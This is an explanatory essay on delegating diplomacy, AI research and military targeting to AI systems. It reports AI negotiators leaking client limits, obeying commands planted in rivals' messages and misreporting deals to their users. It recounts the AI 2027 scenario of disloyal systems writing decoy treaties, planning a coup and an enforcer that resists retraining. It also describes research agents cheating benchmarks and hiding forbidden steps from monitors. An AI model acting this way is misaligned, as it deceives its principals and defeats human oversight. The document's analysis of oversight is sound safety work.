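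Each tenth of probability therefore shifts the range by 10 points, which gives both governments a reason to distort the data they submit. Fearon shows that in a simple bargaining model, an announcement that a state loses nothing by making doesn't reduce the risk of war, because the state will announce whatever gets it the best terms. The same is true of submitting secret data unless somebody can check it. The system's estimate could also leak secrets. If A submits details of a hidden weapon and the estimate jumps from 0.5 to 0.8, B learns that A is hiding something and can start looking for it. And each side would worry that the other had tampered with the system.

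AI would probably help more when the disagreement isn't about secrets. Two military staffs can study the same satellite pictures and reach different forecasts because wars are complicated. Fearon sets these cases aside because he is explaining wars between fully rational states, but real governments do disagree in this way. If each government ran its own model on the same public data and both results were near 0.6, a general who promised 0.8 would at least have to explain what the models had missed.

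### What the negotiation experiments measured

The best-known early test of AI diplomacy used the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players represent European powers before the First World War. They negotiate in private and then all move at once, and nothing binds them to their promises. In 2022 Meta entered a system called Cicero in 40 games of an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, according to Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*.

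A planning program chose Cicero's moves, and a language model trained on about 40,000 human games wrote messages to fit them. The designers tied each message to the move Cicero was then planning, partly to keep it honest. But Cicero revised its plan every time it sent or received a message, so it could break a promise that had matched its plan a few minutes earlier. *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of deceptive AI systems, goes further and claims that Cicero also made a commitment it never intended to keep.

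Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, doubted that Cicero won by talking. They ran 180 games in which seven copies of it played each other and only three could send messages. Sending messages about moves instead of random messages gained a copy about 0.2 supply centres (the territories that count as points), which was not distinguishable from zero. Playing as France instead of Russia gained it 2.8. In about two dozen further games against people, Cicero won nearly every time, but it deceived and persuaded others less than the human players did. Its record is therefore good evidence that it is skilled at tactics, but only weak evidence that it is skilled at diplomacy.

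*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger competition, led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that tested civilian bargaining. In it, 253 people from more than 50 countries wrote instructions for negotiating agents. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, and negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, the terms of a tenancy and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. Agents with warmer instructions reached more deals but got less from each, while agents with more dominant instructions got more from the deals they made.

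The agent that claimed the most value hid commands in its messages that made the other agent reveal its bargaining position. In the territory example, if A learned this way that B would concede 70, A would have no reason to settle for 60. The other agents rated this agent among the worst 4% to deal with, and it did not win overall. The best overall agent planned at length before each negotiation and guarded its plans against such tricks. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile for value claimed and the 97th for the other side's satisfaction.

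Some models newer than GPT-4o-mini also give away secrets. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) tested 17 open-weight models, which anyone can download, as negotiators for consumers over matters such as refunds and bills. Depending on the model, they revealed their client's limit in 2 to 80% of episodes, and obeyed commands planted in the other side's messages in 5 to 57% of the episodes that contained them. Of their agreements, 48% broke at least one duty to the client. Simple rule-based programs completed 92% of the tasks faithfully, so the tasks were feasible, but the best model completed 75%. Models that made more deals were generally more faithful too, but a ministry could not infer from a good average that a particular treaty was sound.

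A negotiator can also mislead its own side about what happened. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), three models negotiated for simulated users in a bicycle sale and a money-dividing game. The agents misreported the negotiation to their users at rates of 11.7 to 15.5%, depending on which model played the user.

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), models playing nations in many-round games exchanged one short, non-binding message before each choice, and the messages made their dealings more stable. This fits Fearon's view that talk can matter when states deal with each other often enough to have reputations to protect. The result is less reassuring about a one-time crisis, and the models in Payne's nuclear games often went further than they had announced.

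Most of these tasks, such as bargaining over a chair, are much easier than diplomacy, where failure to agree may lead to war. The experimenters can also score each deal immediately because they decided in advance what everything was worth. Nobody can score a peace treaty that way, and it may have to survive several changes of government. *TradeWar* (2026), a test that comes closer to real negotiations between countries, warns that it is stylised and not intended for policy recommendations.

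### Getting the terms a government wants

Economists use the term "principal-agent problem" for the difficulty of getting a representative to serve the person it represents. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, discussed earlier, presents one model of it. The problem can arise even with an AI negotiator that has no aims of its own, because a government may not be able to say what it wants. A negotiator told to keep as much land as possible might follow its instructions exactly and still trade the country's only deep harbour for a larger stretch of desert.

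*Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) treats this as the main source of error in its setting, and finds that information about people's past choices can help an agent serve them. But a government has made far fewer choices about war and peace than the hundreds a shopper makes in a year, and different cabinets made them for different reasons. For example, one cabinet may have given up an island to avoid a war, and the next may have won an election by promising never to do so again.

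A rival could also manipulate the negotiator, and an intelligence service would put much more work into this than the competitors in the MIT contest did. If the negotiator runs on a model that anyone can download, the rival can practise on its own copy thousands of times until it finds wording that produces concessions, which it could not do with a human ambassador.

Finally, the negotiator might agree to terms that its government can't understand. Suppose two systems produce a treaty with 4,000 linked clauses on missiles, chips and trade. The foreign ministry could ask its own system to explain them, but if that system made a bad bargain because it misunderstood the ministry's aims, its explanation would probably repeat the mistake. A separately built system should be a better check, provided it doesn't share the first one's errors. The ministry could also test its reviewers by slipping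 harmful clauses into practice treaties.

### The treaty in *AI 2027*

In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagined American and Chinese AI systems negotiating with each other and bypassing their governments. The story follows a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and meant the story as a forecast, not a recommendation. They later clarified that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI, and that their median dates were somewhat later. The story is detailed enough to show where a government could lose control of a negotiation, though it can't show that AI systems would behave this way.

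In the more hopeful of its two endings, American and Chinese leaders meet in June 2028, with AI systems advising them through earpieces and laptops. The American system, Safer-4, is loyal to its government, but the Chinese system, DeepCent-2, secretly offers to betray China in return for resources in space. The two systems settle the real terms between themselves and write a decoy treaty for the public. Safer-4 reports all of this to the White House, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. Both governments approve it. Around 2030, a coup the AI systems had planned for years brings down the Chinese government.

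American diplomats warned China that DeepCent-2 was probably disloyal and offered tests that China could run in its own data centres. The tests showed nothing wrong, but DeepCent-2 may have been in charge of security there by then, so it could have tampered with the results.

In the darker ending, both systems are disloyal. They persuade the two governments to replace them with Consensus-1, a successor they design together. It is supposed to care about both countries but serves the two systems' aims instead, and it eventually kills almost everyone. Human approval doesn't protect the betrayed governments in either ending, because they depend on the AI negotiators to tell them what they are approving.

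Consensus-1 is an enforcer in both endings. In the hopeful ending, its highest priority is to uphold the treaty, ahead of any later order or attempt to retrain it. The two countries gradually replace their computer chips with new ones that can run only treaty-abiding AI. If one country broke the treaty when 30% of its chips were new, it would have to fight that 30% of its own machines as well as all of its rival's.

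Kokotajlo and colleagues argue that this removes the need for trust between the two sides. It could solve Fearon's commitment problem, because the stronger state could no longer choose to break its promise. But both governments would have to trust the enforcer and whoever built it. Kokotajlo and colleagues also write that no one can design such a system until researchers learn how to control superintelligent AI reliably.

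### Adviser, negotiator or enforcer

Using AI only as an adviser avoids most of these dangers, though it may lose some of the gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people played a trading game with different kinds of AI help. They strongly preferred an adviser, but groups gained the most when an AI negotiated by itself. People who only received advice often ignored or changed it to make more cautious offers. This caution was a mistake in a game with fixed scores. But a diplomat who rejects a profitable offer may know that parliament would never accept it, or that it would humiliate an ally. The software may have no information about either.

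The experiment's designers suggest letting the AI negotiate and giving people a limited time to veto the result. For a treaty, this has the same weakness as the "Abort" button in the missile-warning case, since a government that hasn't finished reading would agree by default. Requiring ratification is safer because nothing takes effect until the government approves it. Most treaties can wait months for approval. A ceasefire often can't, but officials could approve a one-page text in an hour if they had decided beforehand what terms they would accept.

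An automatic enforcer goes much further, since it acts after the government has given its approval and possibly against its wishes. The more a state could gain by cheating, the more power the enforcer needs. In the two-year example, A gains 40 by breaking its promise, so the enforcer must be able to impose a loss of more than 40 on A when A is strongest. If A had deposited 50 with a neutral bank beforehand, a fairly simple program could release the money to B when A failed to pay. No deposit is large enough when national survival is at stake, which is why the enforcer in *AI 2027* ends up controlling most of the computers in both countries. An enforcer that powerful could do enormous damage if it mistook a harmless computing project for a violation.

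Governments could instead keep the decision to punish. MIRI's *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from an American research institute, would have a technical body track chips and an executive council approve inspections of suspected violations. The council would at first consist of the United States and China and would have to act unanimously, so either country could apparently block an inspection of itself. Neither could veto automatic enforcement, but no one would check whether an apparent violation was a clerical error. A reasonable compromise would be to let software report violations to both sides automatically, and perhaps impose small penalties that are easy to refund, while officials decide on anything larger.

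Governments should also be able to leave the deal. Many treaties let a state withdraw after giving notice, but Consensus-1 would ignore an order to stop enforcing it, even from a newly elected government that had campaigned on leaving. That is no longer delegation, because the governments could not take their authority back. The same team has since published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China in this scenario verify a ban on runaway AI self-improvement and spend a decade making AI safe, while keeping the arrangement reversible.

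## AI systems that carry out, check and approve AI development

In *AI 2027*, two AI systems design their own replacement, and two governments approve it without any independent way to judge it. Real AI companies haven't gone that far, but they now use AI for much of the work of building AI. A company can let an AI system do research, test new models, monitor other AI systems, write the rules those systems follow, or decide whether to train or release a successor. It can delegate any of these five powers and keep the rest, though people sometimes group them together as AI regulating its own development.

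### Five powers

Companies have gone furthest in delegating research to AI. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026). Anthropic also reported that by August 2026 its model Claude led 26% of its research and development work and at least collaborated on more than 90%. On this scale, an AI leads a task if it completes most of it from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output, whether or not that person understands it.

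Companies have partly delegated testing and monitoring to AI systems, which simulate difficult users, grade a new model's answers and read the code that other AI agents write. People choose which tests count and what to do when a monitor raises an alarm.

People also write the main rules, such as the safety policies that list which abilities call for extra precautions. But an AI system can influence a successor's behaviour without writing any policy. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), Claude Sonnet 5 worked out how to train an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour that people had chosen. After training on only about 2,400 examples, the early version scored close to the released model on those ten.

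| Power | How far companies delegate it in late 2026 | What people still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Doing research | Most code, and many whole tasks | Priorities, major experiments, final approval |
| Testing new models | Much of the running and grading | Which tests count, and what result is good enough |
| Monitoring other AI systems | Much of the routine watching | How to respond to an alarm |
| Writing the rules | Little directly, some through training methods | Safety policies and thresholds |
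| Training or releasing a successor | Not formally | The decision itself |

Company leaders make the final decision, but they rely on tests, summaries and reviews that AI systems increasingly produce. They could end up like the commander at the naval base, who had full authority to decide but only a three-line summary to base the decision on.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of how much AI speeds up this work. METR, a California nonprofit that tests AI models, sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to Anthropic from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staffing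 and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The estimate uses an index that combines a model's scores on many standard tests, or benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The benchmarks are also becoming too easy for the newest models, and they barely measure performance on work without clear answers.

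METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause. It measured people at a company working faster with AI's help, and reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself.

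Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the information could help other developers speed up. Partway through, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions.

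### A threshold of two

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must be a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thought Anthropic had already met it. In an amended securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

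Anthropic's public statements were more cautious than its private ones. In August it told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the same document also called it plausible that the overall speedup had exceeded 2. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one indicator in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. With estimates ranging from 1.3 to 3, the difference between 1.97 and 2 has no scientific meaning. It matters only because Anthropic set the threshold at 2, measured itself against it, and chose how to describe the result.

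Doubling the overall rate of progress probably takes far more than a doubling of researchers' output. Cotra starts from the two main sources of progress, better algorithms and more computing power. If each normally supplies half and computing power keeps growing as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. But finding better algorithms takes computing power for experiments as well as researchers' time. In a simple model where the two matter equally, going three times as fast with the same computing power takes nine times the labour (3²). Cotra's range is 4 to 9, which she raises to about 10 because the easy ideas run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about 12. The model is crude, but if it is roughly right, each researcher is now responsible for several times as much work as before.

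### When improvement feeds on itself

Fast progress is not the same as recursive self-improvement that gathers pace by itself. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the two with a number similar to the one epidemiologists use for infections:

R = χa / σ

Here a is how strongly better AI could raise the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that gain that survives testing, review and deployment, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later generations if R is above 1, and its effect fades if R is below 1.

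Suppose a is 1.5 and σ is 1. A company that gets 60% of the potential gain through its pipeline has an R of 0.9. If it cuts back on review and gets 80% through, R rises to 1.2. In that company, slow human review would keep the process from running away, but an impatient manager would want to remove it first. Human review doesn't have to slow things down this much, because χ can stay high if people evaluate the AI's work efficiently.

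Improvements can also pass between companies. If two companies each have an R of 0.7 on their own, and each gains 0.4 from the other's advances, the combined R is 1.1. Limiting one company's use of AI might therefore not remove the danger.

METR's finding doesn't show whether R is above 1, since a company can also speed up for other reasons. But *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, some of whom wrote *AI 2027*, have brought their forecasts forward in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). They now expect that, unless companies deliberately slow down, at some point in 2027 a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers working without AI.

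### What AI researchers do well, and what they judge badly

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could do alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. They picked ten failures that benchmarks can already measure, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions hidden in a document. For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small, publicly available model. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw the model's score, then repeated this process for up to 48 hours.

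Each method's score was the share of the gap to perfect behaviour that it closed. A method that raised a model's rate of honest answers from 60% to 90%, for example, closed three-quarters of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from several benchmarks so that failing to improve on any one of them brought the total to zero. They also kept one benchmark hidden from the agents and rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general tasks.

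The agents' top methods improved results on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures, and the selected methods kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety also spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures. The best AI method beat the best human one on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't help.

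Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The people couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the AI's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which were probably lucky. But an agent cost about $4 an hour and a human researcher $150, so a company could afford to let agents try many more ideas.

The monitors also detected cheating in about 38 of 1,601 runs (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Others built training data that imitated the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer. The researchers excluded these runs, but any undetected cheating would remain in the results.

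People had already decided what counted as success in this study. AI does much worse when it has to judge which safety research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, against an estimated 77% for humans. With so few pairs, the margin of error is about ten points, so 60% is hard to tell from guessing. In *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*, Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test with newer models. Two scored near chance and one scored below it.

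Agreement with experts is an imperfect measure because the experts may be wrong. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) points out that judgements of an idea often reverse once somebody carries it out. It also describes a model trained on records of which choices had worked in long tasks, whose advice raised another agent's success rate from 14.6% to 33.7%. AI can evidently learn some judgement from records of what worked, but safety research has few such records, especially for systems more capable than any that exist.

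The weakness also appears outside safety. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had AI agents write more than 90,000 research proposals from the literature up to 2025, then compared them with the papers people published in 2026. The agents often found the right general directions but were much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. In blind reviews, experts gave the lowest ratings to the proposals that no human had matched, which suggests that these were not missed opportunities.

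Together, these studies support letting AI search for ways to pass a safety test that people have chosen, but give much less support for letting AI choose the test.

### The oversight gap

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) defines the oversight gap as the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets. Oversight here means both understanding the research and using that understanding to control it. A company may provide less oversight than it could, because reviewing takes time and money.

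Automation can widen or narrow the gap between how much review the work needs and how much it gets. Suppose a company's work needs 1,000 hours of review a week and gets 900, a gap of 100 hours. AI then produces five times as much work and frees enough of the engineers' time for 2,000 hours of review. The amount of review has more than doubled, but the work now needs 5,000 hours, so the gap has grown to 3,000. If the AI's work were reliable enough that each piece needed only 40% as much review, 2,000 hours would close the gap.

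Bodkin and colleagues examined publicly visible code from 224 organisations for signs of a growing gap. Regular contributors submitted a median of 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in the first quarter of 2024. Over the same period, human reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of the earlier rate for changes with traces of AI use, and to 46% for other changes. Yet people still formally reviewed about 80% of the changes without detected AI use, as they had in 2024.

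Fewer comments might just mean better code, and public projects may differ from a company's private ones. Chan and colleagues recommend more direct measurements inside companies, such as how often AI-made errors escape review and how often AI systems take part in high-stakes decisions.

### Checkers that make the same mistakes

A company with too much code for its staff to read can have one AI check it and a second AI check it again. The second check adds less if the second AI makes the same mistakes as the first.

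Suppose AI agents make 1,000 changes to a company's training software, and 20 are flawed. The first checker misses 20% of flaws, so 4 get through. The second checker misses 20% of those 4 if its errors are independent of the first checker's.

| Second checker | Flaws that remain |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Independent of the first | 0.8 |
| Certain to miss half of what the first missed | 2.4 |
| Certain to miss everything the first missed | 4 |

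In the third case, the second checker is bound to miss 2 of the 4 remaining flaws and misses 20% of the other 2, leaving an average of 2.4. In the last case, the second check catches none of the 4. A human reviewer who misses half of all flaws, but whose mistakes are unrelated to the software's, would leave only 2. A mediocre but independent reviewer can therefore be more useful than a much better one that shares the first checker's blind spots.

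A company could measure how much two checkers' blind spots overlap by planting 100 known flaws. If each checker misses about 20% of flaws, the first should miss about 20. If the second then misses 4 of those 20, the two are independent. Missing 12 would indicate that they share half their blind spots, and missing all 20 would mean the second check catches nothing the first missed. The test covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

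Shared errors are a realistic worry because companies often use one model for several jobs. In Chen and colleagues' study, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that approved their code. As further checks, the researchers hid a benchmark from the agents and scored the trained models separately.

### Can anyone else keep up?

The main argument for AI review is the volume of work to be checked. Bodkin and colleagues quote Anthropic's prediction that human review will become "the bottleneck to AI development" if people can't review code as fast as Claude writes it. AI reviewers can work all night, and AI agents leave detailed logs for them to read. Chan and colleagues add that companies can monitor software continuously, while human employees would find such monitoring intolerable. They also compare AI coding to higher-level programming languages, which let developers write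 complex software without working in machine instructions. Few people think programmers lost control of their software when they stopped reading those instructions.

The comparison with a compiler works for routine code. It becomes less useful as AI makes more of the decisions about which experiment to run next or whether a result looks safe, because a compiler follows fixed rules and doesn't make such decisions.

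In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) objects that the checking becomes circular. If people fully automate alignment research, building the automated researcher is the last alignment work they do. A flaw in that system's aims could then pass into every successor it approves. Conitzer accepts that AI can help, and that some automated safety work is better than none if companies press ahead regardless, but calls relying on such work a "Hail Mary".

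AI review also does nothing about conflicts of interest. The company that wants to release a model chooses the reviewer. Management may overrule a human reviewer who rejects too much, but she can resign or talk to a regulator. With an AI reviewer, the company can adjust its instructions or replace it with a more lenient model, and outsiders might never find out. Outsiders can find weaknesses that the company missed. Bot Mutiny reports that, in a three-week exercise, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected production.

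The most lasting harm may be the loss of human understanding. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who used AI to learn a new programming library understood the library less well and were worse at debugging, without working much faster on average. Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore." An Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Two accounts aren't enough to show a trend, but the loss they describe would be hard to reverse, because a company that wanted to take a decision back from AI would need people who still knew how to make it. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, so a company that postpones the problem may find it harder to solve.

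### Asking people to explain the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits, which examine the people responsible for a piece of research instead of the research itself. Independent auditors would work inside a company for months and choose contributions to examine, such as a new training recipe or an experiment and its conclusions. They would prepare in secret, give the team short notice and question it for up to about ninety minutes, much as examiners question a doctoral student. The team could use AI to find and display its work, but not to answer questions.

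For each important aspect, at least one person in the room must understand the design, how the software behaves and why the team made its decisions, but no single person would have to know everything. The team must also be familiar with the results. It wouldn't have to explain why the model itself behaves as it does, because nobody in the field can fully explain that.

The auditors would give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work, including for internal use, until the team could show that it understood the work. Repeated failures would suspend the unit's right to release anything and force it to withdraw affected releases. Teams could appeal, and the company couldn't punish individuals for a bad result.

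Auditors would check only a sample. If people failed to understand a quarter of the company's work, 17 random audits would have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they failed to understand a tenth, 22 audits would have a 90% chance. But if the company had produced 1,000 contributions, those 22 audits would on average find only about two of the hundred that nobody understood. The audits would help measure how well a company understands its work and give staff a reason to keep up with it, but they would miss most individual failures.

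The exemption for the model's own behaviour is sensible but leaves a large gap, because a team could explain every line of its training code and still not know that the training had produced a deceptive model. The auditors also wouldn't fail a team for bad scientific judgement. There are few qualified auditors, most depend on companies for access, and a company racing its competitors would be tempted to soften the standard.

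Nobody has yet tried these audits at a leading AI company. Bodkin and colleagues suggest a three-month pilot with two auditors and at least 22 audits, which would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the staff's. They admit that if the pilot found no gaps, either the staff understood their work or the audits failed to detect what they didn't understand. Auditors could reduce that doubt by also questioning some people about work they had no part in, since those people should fail if the audits work.

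### Conitzer's game

Even a company that takes these worries seriously may continue because it expects a competitor to. Conitzer models two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a developer a benefit of 1 but causes expected damage r to both developers. In the first version of the game, the damage doubles if both start.

| | r = 1/4 | r = 3/4 | r = 3/2 | r = 3/2, damage doesn't add up |
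|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both start | 0.5 each | −0.5 each | −2 each | −0.5 each |
| One starts | 0.75 for it, −0.25 for the other | 0.25 for it, −0.75 for the other | −0.5 for it, −1.5 for the other | −0.5 for it, −1.5 for the other |
| Neither starts | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |

At r = 1/4, both developers start and gain. At r = 3/4, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, so both start and lose. At r = 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a completely selfish developer.

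The last column assumes that one process does all the damage that two would. This would be the case if, for example, self-improvement either always ends in disaster or never does, and nobody knows which. A developer whose rival has started then gets −0.5 by joining in and −1.5 by holding back, so it joins in. If the rival holds back, the developer does better to hold back too. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if living there alone. But if one is already burning candles, the other might as well light some too, since more candles won't change whether the house burns down.

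Conitzer thinks the truth is somewhere between the two versions. When r is 3/2, matching the rival is still the best response as long as the second process adds less than two-thirds of the damage done by the first. Believable promises could then be enough for a deal between the two developers, as in the automation game between states. In the prisoner's dilemma, each developer always has a reason to cheat, so they would need a way to enforce the deal.

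The game counts only damage to the two players. In a disaster, a company's owners might lose their investment, while millions of people who never agreed to the risk could lose much more. The company could therefore reasonably put r at 1/4, while a government counting everyone's losses would put it at 3/2. This gap is a better argument for public rules than the race is, because it would exist even if there were only one company.

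Nobody knows r. At a meeting on AI safety in October 2026, Conitzer joined a group that tried to list the conditions under which self-improvement would be acceptable. Its suggestions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure the resulting AI didn't send probes across the universe. Conitzer thinks the suggestions varied so much because the members imagined different outcomes, from a stronger version of today's AI to one whose thinking people couldn't follow at all.

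### Company rules, outside evaluators and legal bans

Companies have the best information about their own research, and they can act on it quickly. Anthropic at least set a threshold and announced that it had met it, but the company also collected the evidence and decided what the public could see. Bodkin and colleagues add that Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on automation without naming a level at which they would limit it.

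Outside evaluators can correct a company's account. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey that had a small sample and other problems. In November METR contradicted the public impression that acceleration was still clearly below the threshold. But METR couldn't publish its best evidence, make Anthropic complete the abandoned check or order a pause. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic wants the law to require it. Without such a law, a company could end the access after an unwelcome report.

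Governments could see the hidden evidence without showing it to competitors. Chan and colleagues propose confidential reporting to governments, perhaps with published industry-wide totals. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wants the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic's argument for secrecy is weaker against either proposal, since a government isn't a rival AI developer.

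Only the law could force every company in a country to stop. In September 2026 US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and to pause advanced AI development. In November Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, November 2026) reports both steps, and its title is the obvious objection to the broader bill. An American ban would not bind foreign developers, and Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is unlikely to be legally binding.

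A narrower ban also has to define what it forbids. AI already helps to build better AI at every leading company, so banning that would stop most of their current work. If the law forbade only development without any human involvement, a company could comply by keeping one person to approve everything. A 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety called for explicit human approval and assistance whenever an AI system improves itself. Bodkin and colleagues reply that approval without understanding is meaningless, and a comprehension audit would be one way to test for that understanding. A ban set at a fixed level of ability might also fail to prevent self-amplification, which in Burtsev's model can begin at any level. In a survey of 25 AI researchers that Bodkin and colleagues cite, 14 called automated AI research a serious or primary risk, but researchers also doubted that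 anyone could draw an effective red line.

Limits on speed are easier to define. Bodkin and colleagues describe a proposal by Lifland and others to cap the computing power that companies use to make models more capable and to require a delay before they use a new model for AI research. In Burtsev's model, a delay wouldn't bring R below 1, but when research is already very fast, doubling the time between generations would roughly halve the rate at which gains compound. That would give reviewers more time with each model. An inspector could also check a cap or a delay against computing records, without having to judge whether the person who approved the model understood it.

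## Who is responsible when a delegated decision causes harm

In a hypothetical war, an army's targeting software recommends striking a building that it classifies, with 92% confidence, as an enemy command post. The classification is based on heavy radio traffic and vehicles that come and go all night. A captain looks at the recommendation for thirty seconds and approves it. The building is a clinic, the radios and vehicles belong to its ambulances, and the strike kills fourteen people.

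The captain is the obvious person to blame, because the strike needed her approval. But she had 900 recommendations to review in an eight-hour shift, or 32 seconds for each, and her screen didn't show the town's medical sites. The colonel in command set that pace. He knew that the software sometimes mistook protected buildings for military ones, but he had never heard of this building. The defence minister had approved the software a year earlier after reading a summary of its tests. The developer, a private company, had tested it honestly and reported that about one strike in 1,000 would hit a protected building. The software that picked the target can't be put on trial. The state can't be imprisoned, though it can pay compensation.

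### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) argues that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. People normally answer for a machine because they control it. The manufacturer specifies what it will do, and the operator who switches it on accepts responsibility for the results. But a learning machine changes its own rules after it leaves the factory. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that learns from experience which ground is safe to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator didn't command it to do so, and the programmer wrote a sound algorithm, but the rover acted on what it had learned on Mars.

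Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asks whom a court should try. Applied to the clinic, the two arguments combine like this:

1. People are responsible for a harm only if they had enough control over its cause and could foresee it.
2. The captain, the colonel, the minister and the developer each lacked enough control, enough foresight, or both.
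3. The software can't be responsible, because nobody can punish it.
4. So no one is responsible for the fourteen deaths.
5. It is wrong to fight with means that typically leave no one responsible for the people they kill.
6. So it is wrong to use such software in war.

Matthias stops at the fourth step because he thinks it unrealistic to expect societies to give up learning machines. Sparrow goes on to the last step. He thinks the least we owe our enemies is that someone accepts responsibility for killing them, and that the relatives of those killed deserve to know who decided and why. He accepts that accidents happen in every war, so a single case like the clinic would not be enough to condemn a weapon, but he objects to weapons that make such cases normal.

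Sparrow wrote mainly about weapons that choose their own targets, and expected that requiring human approval would avoid the problem for a time. But he saw that a version of it remains when the person making the final decision relies on an AI for the facts. The captain was in much the same position as the fighter pilot in Sparrow's example, who fires at an icon because a computer has marked it as hostile.

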